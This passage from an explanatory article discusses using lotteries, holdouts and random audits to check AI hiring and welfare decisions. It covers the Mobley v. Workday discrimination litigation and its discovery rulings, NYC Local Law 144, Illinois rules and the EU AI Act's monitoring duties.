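The strongest objection to making these decisions by chance is that a random refusal takes a job or a benefit away from someone who would otherwise have had it. An organisation can avoid this by using chance only to accept people it would have refused. In welfare, random refusals would usually be illegal as well, because an agency can't refuse a benefit to someone who meets the legal conditions just to run a test.

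However, accepting extra applicants can mean refusing others when places are limited. If the employer has 1,000 places and fills 180 by lottery, it turns away 180 people whom the tool would have accepted. It can prevent this by creating 180 additional posts, which costs the employer more but keeps those applicants from losing jobs to the experiment.

The lottery can also harm the people it selects. In the example, 126 of the 180 recruits did not do well, and some may have left other jobs to start this one. The employer could reduce the harm by offering more training and a payment to recruits whose jobs don't last.

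A random audit is even easier to justify, because chance decides only which cases get a second look. Claimants have to answer questions and find documents, but those the agency wrongly refused may get their money. Audits of payments are less welcome, because the agency may ask claimants to repay money they have already spent.

When there isn't enough of a service for everyone who qualifies, the agency has to refuse some people. It can ration the service by lottery or by another method, such as a waiting list or a predictive model. Wilder and Welle's method is one compromise, which gives people in greater need better odds.

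### Evidence that can end up in court

An employer that tests its AI may also produce evidence for people who want to sue the employer. In the most closely watched American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's system, sometimes within hours. He and other applicants allege that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this.

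The applicants rely on a theory called disparate impact. They don't have to prove that Workday intended to discriminate if they can show that its tools produced significantly worse results for a protected group, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against federal agencies' use of this theory, but private individuals can still sue under it.

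Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A holdout could help by showing, for example, that most of the people the tool rejected would have done badly. But it could also show that they would have done well, and the employer must pay for the test before it knows the result.

A hiring lottery could help to show whether the software in this case filters people out through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, which may result from illness or disability. The judge refused to drop a claim that it does, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

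Companies have a strong incentive to keep such tests secret. On 29 May 2026, a California federal court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The court also noted that Workday had not sent the data to a regulator and that the company said it did not use the tests for business purposes. Workday could mention publicly that it tested for bias without losing the privilege.

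For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias tests. That makes sense for a company worried about lawsuits, but a test designed to improve hiring has a business purpose, so it may be harder to keep confidential. The ruling could therefore discourage companies from using test results to correct their tools.

The applicants also failed to get data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the court found Workday did not control this data because its contract gives each employer ownership of it. Some of the employers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. In an earlier order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for the records it used to evaluate bias in the models at issue.

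Workday had to produce federal reports about its own workforce. It uses the same tools as its customers, so the court decided that these reports could show what it knew about differences between groups. A vendor that uses its own product may have more evidence to hand over than one that doesn't.

In September 2026, the applicants asked to proceed as a class, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too complex and expensive (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). They say Workday applies common screening logic across employers, so one trial could decide whether it discriminates. Workday replied on 10 November that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions. Workday also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta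 discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

The judge has scheduled a hearing on the class for March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The dispute is partly about shared error, which employers could detect by pooling their results. But the pooled results could also provide the common evidence that a class action needs.

Organisations that never test face less immediate risk. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that there are few lawsuits over AI in hiring partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used it.

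### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated tools that employers use to hire and promote people. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use such a tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that break the law risk civil penalties.

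The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of men and 32% of women, the women's impact ratio is 32/40, or 0.8. The calculation doesn't cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday case. It also doesn't use data on how people perform, so the audit can't detect a tool that rejects good candidates at the same rate in every group.

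Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible has since become more aggressive in its work generally, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A newer law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how these tools affect employees, not of what happens to rejected applicants.

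Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, and has required them to give notice when they use AI in these decisions (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Neither rule requires employers to find out whether individual refusals were mistakes. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 doesn't require this either, since it is non-binding (Sheppard, *The Machine Learning Curve*, 2026).

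The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring outcome feedback. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to filter applications or evaluate candidates, or if public authorities use them to decide who gets benefits. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system must monitor how it operates and tell the provider about risks. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for these systems to 2 December 2027.

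A provider could satisfy Article 72 partly through a holdout, but the Act doesn't require one. It also doesn't specify that "performance" must include how refused applicants would have done, so a provider might monitor only the people its system accepted.

The Act's rules on records are also poorly suited to outcomes that take years to appear. Organisations must keep a high-risk system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, but an employer that judges recruits after two years would need to keep them for at least that long. It may hesitate to do so, because EU data-protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. An employer that plans a follow-up should therefore decide in advance which records it needs and why.

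None of these laws requires anyone to track outcomes for people whom an AI refused. The closest existing duty is to audit a random sample of refusals in American unemployment insurance, and those audits check only whether the claimant qualified.
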